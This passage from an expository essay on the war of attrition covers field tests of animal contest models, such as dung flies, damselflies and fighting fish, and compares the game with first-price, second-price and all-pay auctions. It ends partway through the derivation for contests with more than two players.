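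The strength of the objection depends on whether never-conceding types are real or just a device for choosing an equilibrium. If they are real, there is no reason to let their probability shrink to zero, and Myatt recommends that anyone applying the model calculate how quickly the weaker side leaves at a realistic probability. Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, treats them as real in contests over who will provide a public good, where some players never provide it because they value it at less than their cost of providing it. The equilibrium is essentially unique, and at most one player has a positive chance of providing the good at time zero. If that player does not provide it then, the others still wait.

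Delay can also arise if the weaker side expects to learn more about which side is stronger. Myatt suggests adding an early stage in which fighting produces direct evidence of strength, as in Maynard Smith's tournaments. A side that looks weaker may then stay for a while in the hope that the evidence will show it is the stronger one. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) similarly find in *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* that a firm in a weak position may hold on because market conditions could turn in its favour.

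But the mixed equilibria of the original game do not always survive when conditions change. Georgiadis and colleagues study a game in which two players know each other's payoffs, the payoff from staying fluctuates at random, and the players would receive different amounts if they left. Only pure-strategy equilibria survive, however small the fluctuations and the difference between those amounts are. The mixed equilibria return if either is removed completely.

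## Do animals fight this way?

In 1974 Maynard Smith predicted that display contests between well-matched animals would vary greatly in length, because concession times would follow an exponential distribution. He also predicted that each animal would display at constant intensity until it left, so that its rival could not tell how much longer it would stay.

The second prediction rests on the argument that rivals would ignore an animal's announcements if they could be false and exploit them if they were always true. Maynard Smith pointed out that an animal need not be clever to exploit a true announcement. It could inherit a fixed time for giving up and stay longer only when its opponent makes clear that it will leave soon.

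The most relevant data Maynard Smith knew of came from Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. The contests differed widely in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved much alike until close to the end. Maynard Smith thought this agreed rather well with both predictions, but he admitted that his model did not explain why the fish use so many different displays. Similar behaviour by winners and losers does not prove that the fish learn nothing from each other. In the 2019 Scientific American article *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, the biologists Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood write that fighting fish assess their opponents and are more aggressive towards formidable ones.

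The dilemma applies to announcements that an animal can make without effort or risk. A threat that exposes the animal to danger can work even if some animals bluff. In *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998), Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams give the example of mantis shrimps, which defend cavities in coral rubble. A shrimp that has just moulted cannot fight, yet it threatens intruders more often than other shrimps do, and often drives off much stronger intruders. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams modelled this by assuming that a threat makes an animal easier to injure if the intruder attacks anyway. In the stable outcome, the strongest and weakest residents threaten and those in between do not. Strong residents rarely come to harm because of their threats, and weak ones have no other way to keep their homes. These threats concern strength, however, while Maynard Smith's argument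 was about how long an animal intends to stay.

### Timing dung flies

Parker and Thompson (1980), in *Dung Fly Struggles*, knew of no earlier test of the war of attrition that estimated the prize and the costs as well as timing the contests. They studied male dung flies, which gather around fresh cattle droppings, where females lay their eggs. A male guards his mate until she has finished laying, because the last male to mate fertilises 80 per cent of the eggs she has yet to lay. He usually fends off an attacker in about a second, but if the attacker touches the female, the two males struggle for her. The 69 struggles that Parker and Thompson timed in the field lasted 28.2 seconds on average.

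If the flies were playing the symmetric game and a male lost the same number of eggs for each second he struggled, the lengths of the struggles should follow an exponential distribution. If the female is worth V eggs to a male and he loses c eggs per second of struggling, the average struggle should last V/2c seconds, since it ends when the less persistent male leaves.

A male at a dropping fertilises about 0.23 eggs per minute on average, so he loses at least that many for each minute he struggles. Struggling also uses more energy than searching for females. Parker and Thompson could not measure how much more, but data on other insects suggested between 5 and 100 times as much. Given that range, an average struggle of 28.2 seconds implies a prize of between 1.1 and 21.6 eggs. Their direct estimates of the prize, from earlier experiments on mating, ranged from 3 to 22.5 eggs.

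The lengths of all 69 struggles together also fitted an exponential distribution well. But the fit was less convincing when Parker and Thompson separated the struggles by when they happened and who won.

| Struggles | Number | Average length (seconds) | Exponential? | Prize implied by the model (eggs) | Prize estimated directly (eggs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 28.2 | Yes | 1.1–21.6 | 3–22.5 |
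| During mating, holder wins | 29 | 17.0 | Yes | 0.7–13.1 | 12–22.5 |
| During egg-laying, holder wins | 23 | 24.5 | No | – | Holder 12–15, attacker 3–9 |
| During egg-laying, attacker wins | 14 | 37.9 | No | – | Holder 12–15, attacker 3–9 |

Attackers won the other three struggles, which happened during mating and were too few to test. One very long struggle, which lasted about four and a half minutes, accounts for the poor fit in the third row. Without it, the struggles in that row also look exponential.

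Which male won is stronger evidence against the symmetric game. The male already holding the female won 52 of the 69 struggles, but in the symmetric game each side should win about half. Struggles also tended to last longer when the attacker won, whereas in the symmetric game the length does not depend on who wins. Parker and Thompson concluded that the males were probably using the struggle to find out which of them was stronger. An attacker who has got hold of the female has already overcome much of the holder's advantage, so he may benefit from learning whether he is also the larger male.

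*Dung fly struggles*, a follow-up by Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker, supported this explanation. The attacker was almost always larger than the male guarding the female, and the males' persistence depended on their relative size. The male that held out longer still won, as in a war of attrition, but the males did not choose when to give up independently of their opponents.

An exponential fit shows only that contests ended at a roughly constant rate. Random disturbances that broke up contests, or tiny private differences in how much the males valued the prize, would produce the same distribution. A poor fit isn't decisive either, unless each second of struggling costs the same. The comparison with the value of the prize could in principle rule out more, but it was a weak test here because the highest estimate of the cost was twenty times the lowest.

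### Three rules for giving up

Later researchers focused less on the distribution of contest lengths and more on what makes the loser leave. An animal's fighting ability, which biologists call its *resource-holding potential*, may depend on size, weapons or energy reserves. Three models make different assumptions about how this ability affects the decision to give up.

In the *energetic war of attrition*, which Payne and Pagel proposed in 1996, each animal has a limit on the energy it can use and leaves when it reaches that limit. Suppose an animal can use 20 units of energy and displaying takes 2 units per minute. It will leave after ten minutes if its rival is still there, whether the rival could have lasted eleven minutes or an hour. The weaker animal loses, but each animal decides when to leave by *self-assessment*, as in the contest with private values, without comparing itself with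 its rival.

*Gradually escalating fights and displays* (Payne, 1998) introduced the *cumulative assessment model*, in which costs inflicted by the opponent also count towards the animal's limit. If the opponent in this example inflicts damage of 2 per minute, costs build up at 4 per minute and the animal leaves after five minutes. If a stronger opponent inflicts 3 per minute, the animal leaves after four minutes. Despite the model's name, the animal does not have to assess its opponent, because it leaves when it reaches its own limit.

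The *sequential assessment model*, which Enquist and Leimar published in 1983, treats fighting as a way of gathering information. According to *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, an Oxford University Press textbook supplement, the animals cannot usefully judge each other before the contest, but their estimates improve as it proceeds. In this process, called *mutual assessment*, an animal leaves when it has enough evidence that it is the weaker one, which may be long before it is exhausted.

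The model works like statistical sampling. Suppose each bout of pushing gives an animal an estimate of the difference in strength, with a standard error of 1 unit. After n bouts, the average estimate has a standard error of 1/√n. If the animal leaves when the average puts it two standard errors behind, it will typically need about four bouts to detect that its rival is stronger by 1 unit, and about sixteen if the difference is half a unit. In the full model, the evidence an animal needs also depends on the costs and the prize, but closely matched animals still fight for longer because it is harder for them to tell which is weaker.

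Mutual assessment seems the more efficient way to settle a contest, because a weak animal can leave a fight it would lose anyway before it reaches its own limit. Briffa and Elwood (2009) point out in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests* that some animals may lack the cognitive abilities mutual assessment requires, although biologists assumed for years that most animals used it.

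### Why the obvious test misleads

If animals assess each other, contests should be shorter when the opponents differ more. Biologists found this pattern in nearly every species they studied and took it as evidence of mutual assessment. *The mismeasure of animal contests* (Taylor and Elwood, 2003) showed that the same pattern appears when animals know nothing about their opponents.

Contests can be shorter on average when the animals differ more in size, even if neither animal assesses its rival. Suppose animals' sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and each animal will stay for as many minutes as its size. The contest ends when the smaller animal leaves, so the larger animal's size has no effect on how long the contest lasts. If the two are the same size, the contest lasts five minutes on average. If their sizes differ by 8, the smaller one must be between 0 and 2, so the contest lasts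 only one minute on average. Across all pairs, the correlation between size difference and contest length is −0.5.

Taylor and Elwood therefore recommended relating contest length to the loser's and the winner's fighting ability separately. Under self-assessment, a stronger loser makes the contest longer, while the winner's strength should have little effect. Under mutual assessment, a stronger loser should also make it longer, but a stronger winner should shorten it, because the loser realises sooner that it is outmatched.

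This test changed the interpretation of some well-known contests. Male stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, face each other as if comparing the width of their heads. An early study concluded that they were making this comparison, because contests were shorter when the difference between the males was greater. When researchers reanalysed the data, they found that the loser's size affected the length of the contest but the winner's did not. Males of the orb-weaving spider *Metellina mengei* stretch out their long front legs during a fight, apparently to compare them. Scientific American reports that the winner's size did not affect the length of these contests either.

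The winner's size can still be misleading on its own. In the example with sizes from 0 to 10, it has a correlation of +0.5 with contest length, because only a large winner can have a large loser. An analysis that includes both sizes would correctly show that only the loser's size affects how long the contest lasts. Briffa (2014) applies the test to wars between states in *What Determines the Duration of War?* and argues that we can rule out mutual assessment if contests last longer when either side is stronger.

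Shorter contests when the winner is stronger are harder to interpret, because the loser may have recognised the winner's strength or may have reached its limit sooner because a strong opponent did more damage. The sequential and cumulative models make the same predictions about the effects of fighting ability, so Briffa and Elwood recommend also looking at how the fight develops.

| Model | An animal leaves when | Effect of a stronger loser | Effect of a stronger winner | Intensity of the fight |
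|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic war of attrition | Its own exertions have cost it as much as it can bear | Longer contest | None, or a slightly longer contest | May stay constant, rise or fall within a phase |
| Cumulative assessment | Its exertions and the damage it has suffered reach its limit | Longer contest | Shorter contest | May stay constant, rise or fall within a phase |
| Sequential assessment | It has enough evidence that it is weaker | Longer contest | Shorter contest | Rises from one phase to the next, but is constant within each |

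Jennings and colleagues found that male fallow deer clashed head-on less often as a fight went on. This decline is compatible with self-assessment, but not with the steady progression the sequential model predicts.

Researchers can also stage contests between equally sized animals, with some pairs small and others large. If each animal leaves when it reaches its own limit, large pairs should fight longer. If animals respond only to the difference between them, small and large pairs should fight for about the same time.

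### Damselflies and butterflies

Damselflies show how the stronger animal can win consistently without either animal assessing the other. Jim Marden and Jonathan Waage staged territorial contests between male *Calopteryx maculata* damselflies. They used fat reserves as a measure of strength, and the male with less fat gave up more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet contests between unequal males were no shorter than those between well-matched ones. Fat is stored inside the body, and Marden found no link between a male's reserves and visible features such as his wingspan, so a rival may be unable to tell how much fat he has.

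Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Lee Dugatkin built a war of attrition in which each male knows only his own fat reserves. He chooses what fraction of them to spend before giving up, and winning is worth more to him the more fat he has left. He will lose to weaker males if he is prepared to spend too little, and waste fat on contests with males he cannot outlast if he is prepared to spend too much. In the stable outcome, all males are prepared to spend the same fraction, at least half. The fatter male always wins, and only the loser spends the full fraction.

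This outcome exists only if reserves vary enough within the population. Their standard deviation must exceed a threshold that is never much more than half the average. In Marden's damselflies the standard deviation was 51 per cent of the average, so the model could apply to them, but the data do not show that it does. When Marden added further contests, the fatter male won 86 per cent of the time. Among contests longer than 500 seconds, the loser's reserves explained 29 per cent of the variation in length, and the difference between the males' reserves explained 14 per cent. American Scientist calls the results inconclusive, since both figures are far below 100 per cent. The results fit self-assessment somewhat better. Because the loser's reserves are part of the difference, the weaker correlation could be a by-product of the stronger one, as Taylor and Elwood later showed.

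Male butterflies of many species compete for sunlit clearings by flying around each other until one leaves. They have no weapons, and in 2001 Kemp and Wiklund argued that these contests were excellent examples of the war of attrition. But it is not clear what makes a butterfly persistent. *Agonistic display or courtship behavior?* (Takeuchi 2016) compares studies of several species. If energy limits decided the contests, we might expect territory owners to have more fat than intruders. Owners had more fat in one of six species and less in another, with no clear difference in the other four.

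Biologists have also used butterflies as an example of a contest settled by a label, in this case ownership. Davies removed male speckled wood butterflies from their territories and found that they could not win the territories back from males that had moved in. This suggested that the current owner wins, whichever male that is. Later studies of the species found that returning males could retake their territories.

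Takeuchi questions whether these butterfly contests are wars of attrition. The standard models assume that a displaying animal can harm an opponent even if the opponent does not display. Otherwise, an animal could save energy by pausing while its rival continued. The models also assume that animals know they are facing a rival. Nobody has confirmed either assumption for butterflies. Takeuchi and colleagues propose instead that each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female, and leaves once that seems too unlikely. If stronger males are willing to keep chasing when the chance is lower, this would produce the same relation between strength and contest length that the standard models predict. A correlation that fits the war of attrition is therefore weak evidence for it unless researchers also check that the model's assumptions hold.

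### What 36 species have in common

*All by myself?* (Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto, 2019) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Its database contained 174 effect sizes from 36 species. Each effect size measured how strongly contest length was related to a trait, such as body size, in winners or losers.

When researchers paired animals at random, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no overall relationship with contest length. The results were similar for species that fight with and without physical contact, and closely related species were not much more alike than others. In pairs matched for fighting ability, contests lasted longer when both animals were strong. Pinto and colleagues concluded that most species follow the rules of the war of attrition or its energetic version.

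The result for matched pairs is particularly useful because we would expect it if animals give up when they reach their own limits, but not if they respond only to differences in strength. The lack of a pattern for winners is weaker evidence, because an average near zero could mean that the winner's strength never matters, or that it lengthens contests in some species and shortens them in others.

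"War of attrition" also has a broader meaning here than it had in 1974. The meta-analysis supports the idea that losers give up when they reach a limit set by their own condition. It does not show that well-matched animals choose their concession times at random, that those times follow an exponential distribution, or that contestants gain nothing on average. Pinto and colleagues also found that behaviour in most species conflicted with some assumptions of war-of-attrition models.

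Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* why some species use mutual assessment and others do not. They expected mutual assessment to evolve where fights are costly. An animal that relies on self-assessment fights to its limit every time it loses, which could shorten its life if its opponents have dangerous weapons.

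Massote and colleagues started with the 2019 database and kept only traits that affected who won, which left 72 effect sizes. A new search produced 1,350 results but added only eight effect sizes, from four new species. The final 80 effect sizes, 40 for losers and 40 for winners, again came from 36 species. In 22 of these species, the animals use weapons on each other, and the researchers classed their contests as high-cost. The other 14 fight without weapons or do not touch at all.

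The result was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In the high-cost species, stronger losers fought for longer and the winner's strength had no consistent effect, which suggests self-assessment. Among the low-cost species, five appeared to use self-assessment, five appeared to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither. The clearest support for self-assessment therefore came from animals that fight with weapons, although Maynard Smith had devised the game for displays without serious injury.

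Massote and colleagues suggest that the benefits of winning may explain both the weapons and the persistence. In some fig wasps, males that lose a fight rarely get to mate, and they often fight to the death with their enlarged jaws. Such a male may have little reason to leave even if he knows his opponent is stronger. By contrast, a male damselfly that loses his territory can look for another or find a different way to mate. Another possibility is that animals cannot easily judge an opponent while grappling with it.

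The contrast between the two groups is less certain than the headline result suggests. The average effect for losers in the low-cost group was imprecise because it came from only 14 species, and its confidence interval only just included zero. Results also varied widely within the groups, with about 87 per cent of the variation between effect sizes due to something other than sampling error. A rule that fits high-cost species on average may therefore not describe a particular species well.

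The same data are evidence against Maynard Smith's prediction of constant intensity, at least for contests in general. Massote and colleagues found escalation from less costly to more costly behaviour in 30 of the 36 species, including 91 per cent of the high-cost species and 71 per cent of the low-cost ones. Both animals may escalate together, so escalation does not necessarily reveal when either will leave. But a model in which each animal displays at a fixed intensity until it quits leaves out much of what happens in these fights.

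### Does each species have one rule?

Some animals use different rules for giving up at different stages of a contest. Mangrove killifish display before they fight, and a smaller fish is more likely to back down at this stage if its rival is much larger. Once they start fighting, they seem to learn nothing more about each other, and the loser's own condition determines when it leaves. Combining data from the two stages could produce evidence for either rule.

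In other species, the two contestants follow different rules. A hermit crab that wants another's shell raps its own against it until the defender comes out or the attacker gives up. Arnott and Elwood's research suggests that defenders respond to how vigorously the attacker raps, while attackers learn little or nothing about the defender. Arnott and his colleagues found that pigs can assess each other, but need practice in earlier contests to do it well. Piglets that had mixed with another litter before weaning had shorter contests with unfamiliar pigs later on.

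Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019), in *Further mismeasures of animal contests*, argue that researchers should stop assigning each species to a single category. In their view, assessment strategies belong to individuals and can change within a contest or between contests. They place mutual assessment at the midpoint of a range from using only information about oneself to using only information about the opponent.

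Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023) are more doubtful about the evidence as a whole. In *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, they call experimental verification of the game-theoretic models "elusive", partly because researchers can rarely measure fighting ability directly and partly because the models describe little of what animals do from moment to moment. They propose tracking how rivals move towards and away from each other, and describing this movement as a balance of attraction and repulsion. In their simulations, self-assessment and mutual assessment correspond to different settings of the same model, and each produces the expected relation between fighting ability and contest length. With enough recorded contests, researchers could estimate the attraction and repulsion directly from the animals' movements.

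## How does the war of attrition compare with other auctions?

Suppose that instead of waiting, Ann and Ben each write down a concession time and hand it to a referee, who awards the $10 to whoever wrote the longer time and charges both $1 for each minute of the shorter one. Their payoffs are the same as if they had waited. The written times are sealed bids. The winner pays the second-highest bid and the loser pays his or her own, so Krishna and Morgan remark that "second-price all-pay auction" might be a better name for the war of attrition.

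With two bidders, the first exit ends the contest. The sealed and waiting versions are then strategically equivalent, as Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) note in *Less fighting than expected*, although people may behave differently when they can watch their costs rise. With three bidders, the first exit leaves two who have learned something about their rivals and may want to change their plans, which a sealed bid does not allow. According to Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, the sealed version can have a symmetric equilibrium with any number of bidders, but the waiting version has none with more than two if contestants can see each other leave.

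### Four auctions, one average payment

In most auctions only the winner pays. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. If losers must also pay their own bids, the first-price auction becomes the first-price all-pay auction, and the second-price auction becomes the war of attrition.

Suppose two bidders have private values, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the symmetric equilibria, a bidder with value x bids

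- x/2 in the first-price auction,
- x in the second-price auction,
- x²/2 in the first-price all-pay auction, and
- −x − ln(1 − x) in the war of attrition.

The table shows Ann's results when values range from $0 to $10 and hers is $8, so she wins 80 per cent of the time.

| Auction | Ann's bid | Average payment if she wins | Payment if she loses | Average payment overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0 | $3.20 |
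| Second-price | $8.00 | $4.00 | $0 | $3.20 |
| First-price all-pay | $3.20 | $3.20 | $3.20 | $3.20 |
| War of attrition | $8.09 | $1.98 | $8.09 | $3.20 |

A bidder pays the same amount on average in all four auctions, even though her bids differ greatly. On the scale from 0 to 1, a bidder with value x pays x²/2 on average. The average over all values is 1/6 per bidder, so the two bidders together pay 1/3 on average, or $3.33 when values go up to $10.

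The total payment varies more in the war of attrition, where it has no upper limit. In the first-price all-pay auction, nobody bids more than $5, so the total never exceeds $10. *The Sealed-Bid War of Attrition* (Heller, 2026) simulated 50,000 auctions of each kind and found that the standard deviation of the total payment was 0.58 in the war of attrition and 0.21 in the first-price all-pay auction, or $5.80 and $2.10 on the larger scale. Winners also gain more on average in the war of attrition ($5.00, compared with $4.17), and losers lose more ($1.67, compared with $0.83).

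### Why the payment rule drops out

In the private-value contest, a one-cent rise in Ann's value raised her average gain by one cent times her chance of winning. This holds whatever the rule for who pays what, as long as Ann is bidding as well as she can, so that a small change in her bid makes almost no difference to her. If two auctions give a bidder with each value the same chance of winning, and the bidder with the lowest value gains nothing in either, then a bidder with any given value must have the same average gain in both auctions, and therefore the same average payment. This result is called the *revenue equivalence* theorem.

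When the higher of two values always wins, the average payment of a bidder with value x is her chance of winning times x, less her average gain:

xF(x) − ∫ F(z) dz = ∫ z f(z) dz, with z running from the lowest value L to x.

We can derive the bids from this. In the first-price all-pay auction a bidder always pays her bid, so the bid is the integral, which is x²/2 in the example. In the war of attrition, bidding slightly more raises Ann's payment only if Ben outlasts her, which has probability 1 − F(x). Her average payment therefore rises with her value at the rate [1 − F(x)]T′(x), which must equal x f(x). This gives the same equation for T′(x) that we got by comparing the cost of waiting with the chance that Ben leaves.

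Levin, in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*, allows payments to depend on the bids in any way, provided that the highest bidder wins. The theorem also requires that bidders care only about their average payoff, that their values be independent draws from the same distribution, and that the prize go to the bidder who values it most. The lopsided equilibria of the war of attrition break the last condition even when both sides' values come from the same distribution. With γ equal to 10, Ann and Ben's contest lasted 1.01 minutes on average, so together they spent $2.02 instead of $3.33. The first-price all-pay auction does not have this problem, since Amann and Leininger proved that it has only one equilibrium.

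Risk aversion also breaks the equivalence. Hörisch and Kirchkamp study bidders who value the prize equally but have private costs, and who dislike a given gamble equally no matter how much they have already won or lost. In the war of attrition, risk aversion lowers every bid by the same proportion. In the first-price all-pay auction, bidders who are likely to lose bid less, but those who are likely to win may bid more to avoid narrowly missing the prize. Total bids fall in both auctions, and they fall further in the war of attrition with the numbers from Hörisch and Kirchkamp's experiment.

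### More than two sealed bids

With n bidders, Ann wins if she outbids the highest of her n − 1 rivals, so only that rival matters to her. The formula for her bid is unchanged except that the distribution of the highest rival value, F(z)ⁿ⁻¹, replaces F(z). With three bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives

T(x) = ∫₀ˣ 2z² / (1 − z²) dz = ln[(1 + x)/(1 − x)] − 2x.

If values go up to $10, a bidder who values the prize at $5 bids $0.99 against two rivals, compared with $1.93 against one, because the bidder is less likely to have the highest value. A bidder who values the prize at $9 bids $11.44, compared with $14.03. Average total payments still rise, from $3.33 to $5.00. In each case, they equal the average second-highest value, which is what a second-price auction would collect on average.

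### When good news for one bidder is good news for all

When two firms estimate the size of the same market, their estimates are related. Auction theorists call such signals *affiliated*, which roughly means that a high signal for one bidder makes high signals for the others more likely. Milgrom and Weber ranked the ordinary auctions under this assumption in 1982, and Krishna and Morgan later extended the ranking to auctions in which losers pay.

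Let x be Ann's signal and y the highest signal among her rivals. Write v(x, y) for the prize's expected value to her given both, f(y | x) for the density of y given x, and λ(y | x) for the corresponding hazard rate. In the symmetric equilibrium of the war of attrition, bids rise with signals at the rate

v(x, x) λ(x | x),

and in the first-price all-pay auction at the rate

v(x, x) f(x | x).

The equilibrium bid formula for the war of attrition contains a hazard rate, because raising a bid increases what the bidder pays only if a rival is still in. The all-pay auction's formula has a density instead, since a higher bid there always means a higher payment.

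These are equilibria if, for every y, v(x, y)λ(y | x) rises with x in the war of attrition and v(x, y)f(y | x) rises with x in the first-price all-pay auction. The first condition implies the second. When rivals with signal y are leaving the war of attrition, v(x, y)λ(y | x) is what Ann stands to gain by staying slightly longer. A higher signal makes the prize look better to her, but it also makes strong rivals more likely and an early exit by them less likely. The war of attrition needs the condition because, if the second effect is larger, a higher signal may make her want to leave sooner.

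Krishna and Morgan give an extreme example, due to Weber, in which two bidders' signals are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2. A bidder whose signal is just below 1 almost certainly has the higher signal and bids a lot, while a bidder whose signal is just above 1 almost certainly has the lower signal and bids nearly nothing. Bids therefore cannot rise steadily with signals.

The war of attrition raises at least as much revenue on average as any of the other three auctions when its condition holds. The first-price auction raises the least. The second-price auction and the first-price all-pay auction lie in between, and their order varies. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, two bidders know their own values, which lie between 0 and 1 and have the joint density (4/5)(1 + xy). If values again go up to $10, average revenue is $3.68 in the first-price auction, $3.73 in the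 second-price auction, $3.80 in the first-price all-pay auction and $3.90 in the war of attrition.

The ranking depends on how much of the gain from a better signal a bidder can keep. Suppose Ann's signal improves but her bid stays the same. She now expects stronger rivals. In a second-price auction, she therefore expects to pay more if she wins, since a rival's bid sets the price. In a first-price auction, stronger rivals mean that she wins less often and so pays less often, but if losers also pay, losing does not spare her the payment. Having a rival's bid set the price and making losers pay each cause payments to rise faster with a bidder's signal, and the war of attrition does both. Krishna and Morgan warn that this is only an intuition, because the two features together could in principle have had a weaker effect than one alone, and they prove the ranking separately.

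The war of attrition can even leave bidders with no gain on average. In another of Krishna and Morgan's examples, the prize is worth √(x + y) to both bidders, and the hazard rate of the rival's signal is 1/(2√(x + y)). The product of the two is ½ whatever Ann's signal is. She is therefore indifferent among all bids, as in the contest with a known common value, and her average gain is zero. In their model, bidders in both ordinary auctions always gain something on average from their private information.

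### How far the ranking holds

Chi and colleagues examine what happens when affiliation is too strong for Krishna and Morgan's condition. They simplify the problem by giving each bidder only two possible signals. Suppose two bidders each value the prize at $10 or $20, with equal chances, and let the probability that they have the same value vary. Their formulas imply these average total payments:

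| Chance that both have the same value | War of attrition | First-price all-pay | First-price or second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | $12.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| 55% | $14.20 | $13.75 | $12.75 |
| 75% | $15.80 | $16.00 | $13.75 |

The first row shows revenue equivalence and the second shows Krishna and Morgan's ranking. In the third row, a bidder who values the prize at $20 expects that the rival probably does too, and sometimes bids less than a bidder who values it at $10 would. Both all-pay auctions then leave the bidders with no gain on average, so they differ only in how often the prize goes to the bidder who values it less. When one value is $10 and the other $20, this happens about 18 per cent of the time in the war of attrition and 10 per cent in the first-price all-pay auction, so the seller collects less in the war of attrition.

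In this example, the bidder with the higher value always wins the war of attrition only if the chance of equal values is below about 59 per cent. For the first-price all-pay auction, the limit is 67 per cent. Chi and colleagues find that, with two bidders, the war of attrition always collects more than the ordinary auctions but can collect more or less than the first-price all-pay auction. If the prize is worth the same to both bidders, it cannot go to the wrong one, and the war of attrition still collects more.

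Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities one faces, can overturn the ranking. Stong's *Ambiguity aversion in the all-pay auction and war of attrition* finds that when bidders have this aversion, the war of attrition raises less revenue than either the first-price all-pay auction or the second-price auction.

### When everyone's value is public

If Ann is known to value the prize at $10 and Ben at $5, she can win either ordinary auction by paying about $5. In the first-price all-pay auction, each bidder could beat a predictable bid by bidding slightly more, so both randomise. Ann picks a bid between $0 and $5, with every amount equally likely. Ben bids nothing half the time and otherwise picks his bid the same way. Ann wins three times in four. On average, she gains $5, Ben gains nothing, and together they pay $3.75.

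In the war of attrition, if both randomise and neither concedes at the start, the contest lasts three and a third minutes on average, so together they pay an average of $6.67. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, proves that the same order holds for any two bidders whose costs are proportional to their bids. The war of attrition collects the most, followed by the ordinary auctions and then the first-price all-pay auction, unless the bidders are alike, in which case all collect the same. The order can change if costs are not proportional to bids. If both bidders value the prize at 1 and a payment of b costs them b², average total payments are 1.33 in the first-price all-pay auction, 1.25 in the war of attrition and 1 in the ordinary auctions.

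Vartiainen's comparison uses only the equilibrium in which both sides randomise from the start. He excludes equilibria in which one side gives up at once, arguing that they are not subgame perfect. But Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson found that they can be subgame perfect when there is no deadline. In an equilibrium where Ben leaves immediately, the war of attrition raises no revenue.

Would bidders want their values to become public? Morath and Münster (2008), in *Private versus complete information in auctions*, found that in several standard auctions it makes no difference to their average payoffs. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010) give a short proof for the first-price all-pay auction in *Information sharing in contests*. When values are public, a bidder with value x gains x − y against a rival with a lower value y, and nothing against a rival with a higher one. Averaged over the rival's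 possible values, this is

∫ (x − y) f(y) dy, with y running from L to x,

which equals the gain with private values, ∫ F(z) dz.

Bidders do pay less when values are public. They randomise, so the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins, and the prize is worth less to the winner on average. Since the bidders' gains are the same whether values are public or private, their total payments must fall by the same amount as the prize's average worth to the winner. With values spread evenly between $0 and $10, that worth falls from $6.67 to $6.11, and total payments fall from $3.33 to $2.78. In a first-price auction the bidder with the higher value wins either way, so Morath and Münster find no change in revenue.

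The war of attrition does not fit this pattern, because publishing the values brings back the choice among equilibria. For the same spread of values:

| Auction | Average total with private values | Average total with public values |
|---|---|---|
| First-price or second-price | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| First-price all-pay | $3.33 | $2.78 |
| War of attrition, if the lower value leaves at once | $3.33 | $0 |
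| War of attrition, if both randomise from the start | $3.33 | $4.09 |

Morath and Münster also considered payment rules that mix the war of attrition with the first-price all-pay auction. According to Sorokin and Winter, they found that publishing the values under these rules raises bidders' payoffs and lowers revenue. But this result depends on the equilibrium they select, and the two rows for the war of attrition show how much that choice matters.

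### When nobody collects the revenue

A seller prefers the auction that collects the most, but when two birds display at each other, nobody receives the energy they spend. Vartiainen notes that we can read revenue either literally or as the "aggregate loss of resources". On the second reading, the auctions that rank higher in Krishna and Morgan's revenue ranking are worse because they waste more. If rivals' information is positively related, but not too strongly, a war of attrition wastes at least as much on average as any of the other three formats would collect. A first-price auction would give the prize to the same contestant, and its smaller payments would go to someone who could use them.

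Sellers have reasons to avoid the war of attrition too. Krishna and Morgan point out that bidders have less reason to enter an auction that takes more from them, and that competing sellers may offer them better terms. Bidders may also be risk-averse, or know one another and expect to meet again.

In many contests, the effort is neither a payment to a seller nor entirely wasted. Firms that compete to develop a product, for example, spend money on research, and some of what they learn may benefit others. Kovenock and colleagues use the first-price all-pay auction to ask whether such firms should be allowed to agree to share information about how much they value winning. The firms' average profits are the same whether or not they share. If their effort is worthless to everyone else, sharing saves $0.56 of effort in the example above but loses $0.56 by sometimes giving the prize to a firm that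 values it less, so society neither gains nor loses. Firms compete harder when they keep their values secret, so outsiders are better off with secrecy if the effort benefits them and with sharing if it harms them, as pollution or disruption might.

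## What changes with more than two contestants?

When three firms fight over a market that can support only one, two must keep fighting after the first exits. The firm that left may or may not keep losing money until the contest ends, and Bulow and Klemperer (1999) showed in *The Generalized War of Attrition* that the outcome depends heavily on whether it does.

In Bulow and Klemperer's model, N + K contestants compete for N prizes, so the contest ends when K of them have left. Each contestant privately knows how much it values a prize, and these values are drawn independently from a common distribution F. Each contestant pays 1 per minute until it leaves, and c per minute from then until the contest ends. If c is 0, leaving stops the losses, as when a firm closes its plant. If c is 1, contestants who leave keep paying the full rate until the contest ends, as when firms cannot sell a new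 product until the whole industry has agreed on a technical standard.

### How long each contestant waits

Suppose Ann's value is x, and contestants with value x are now leaving. Let T<sub>k</sub>′(x) be the extra time that contestants wait per extra unit of value when k more contestants must leave before the contest ends.

If k is 1, the next exit ends the contest, as it does with two contestants. The earlier formula for two still applies, except that Ann now has N rivals and any of them might leave, so

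T<sub>1</sub>′(x) = N x f(x) / [1 − F(x)].

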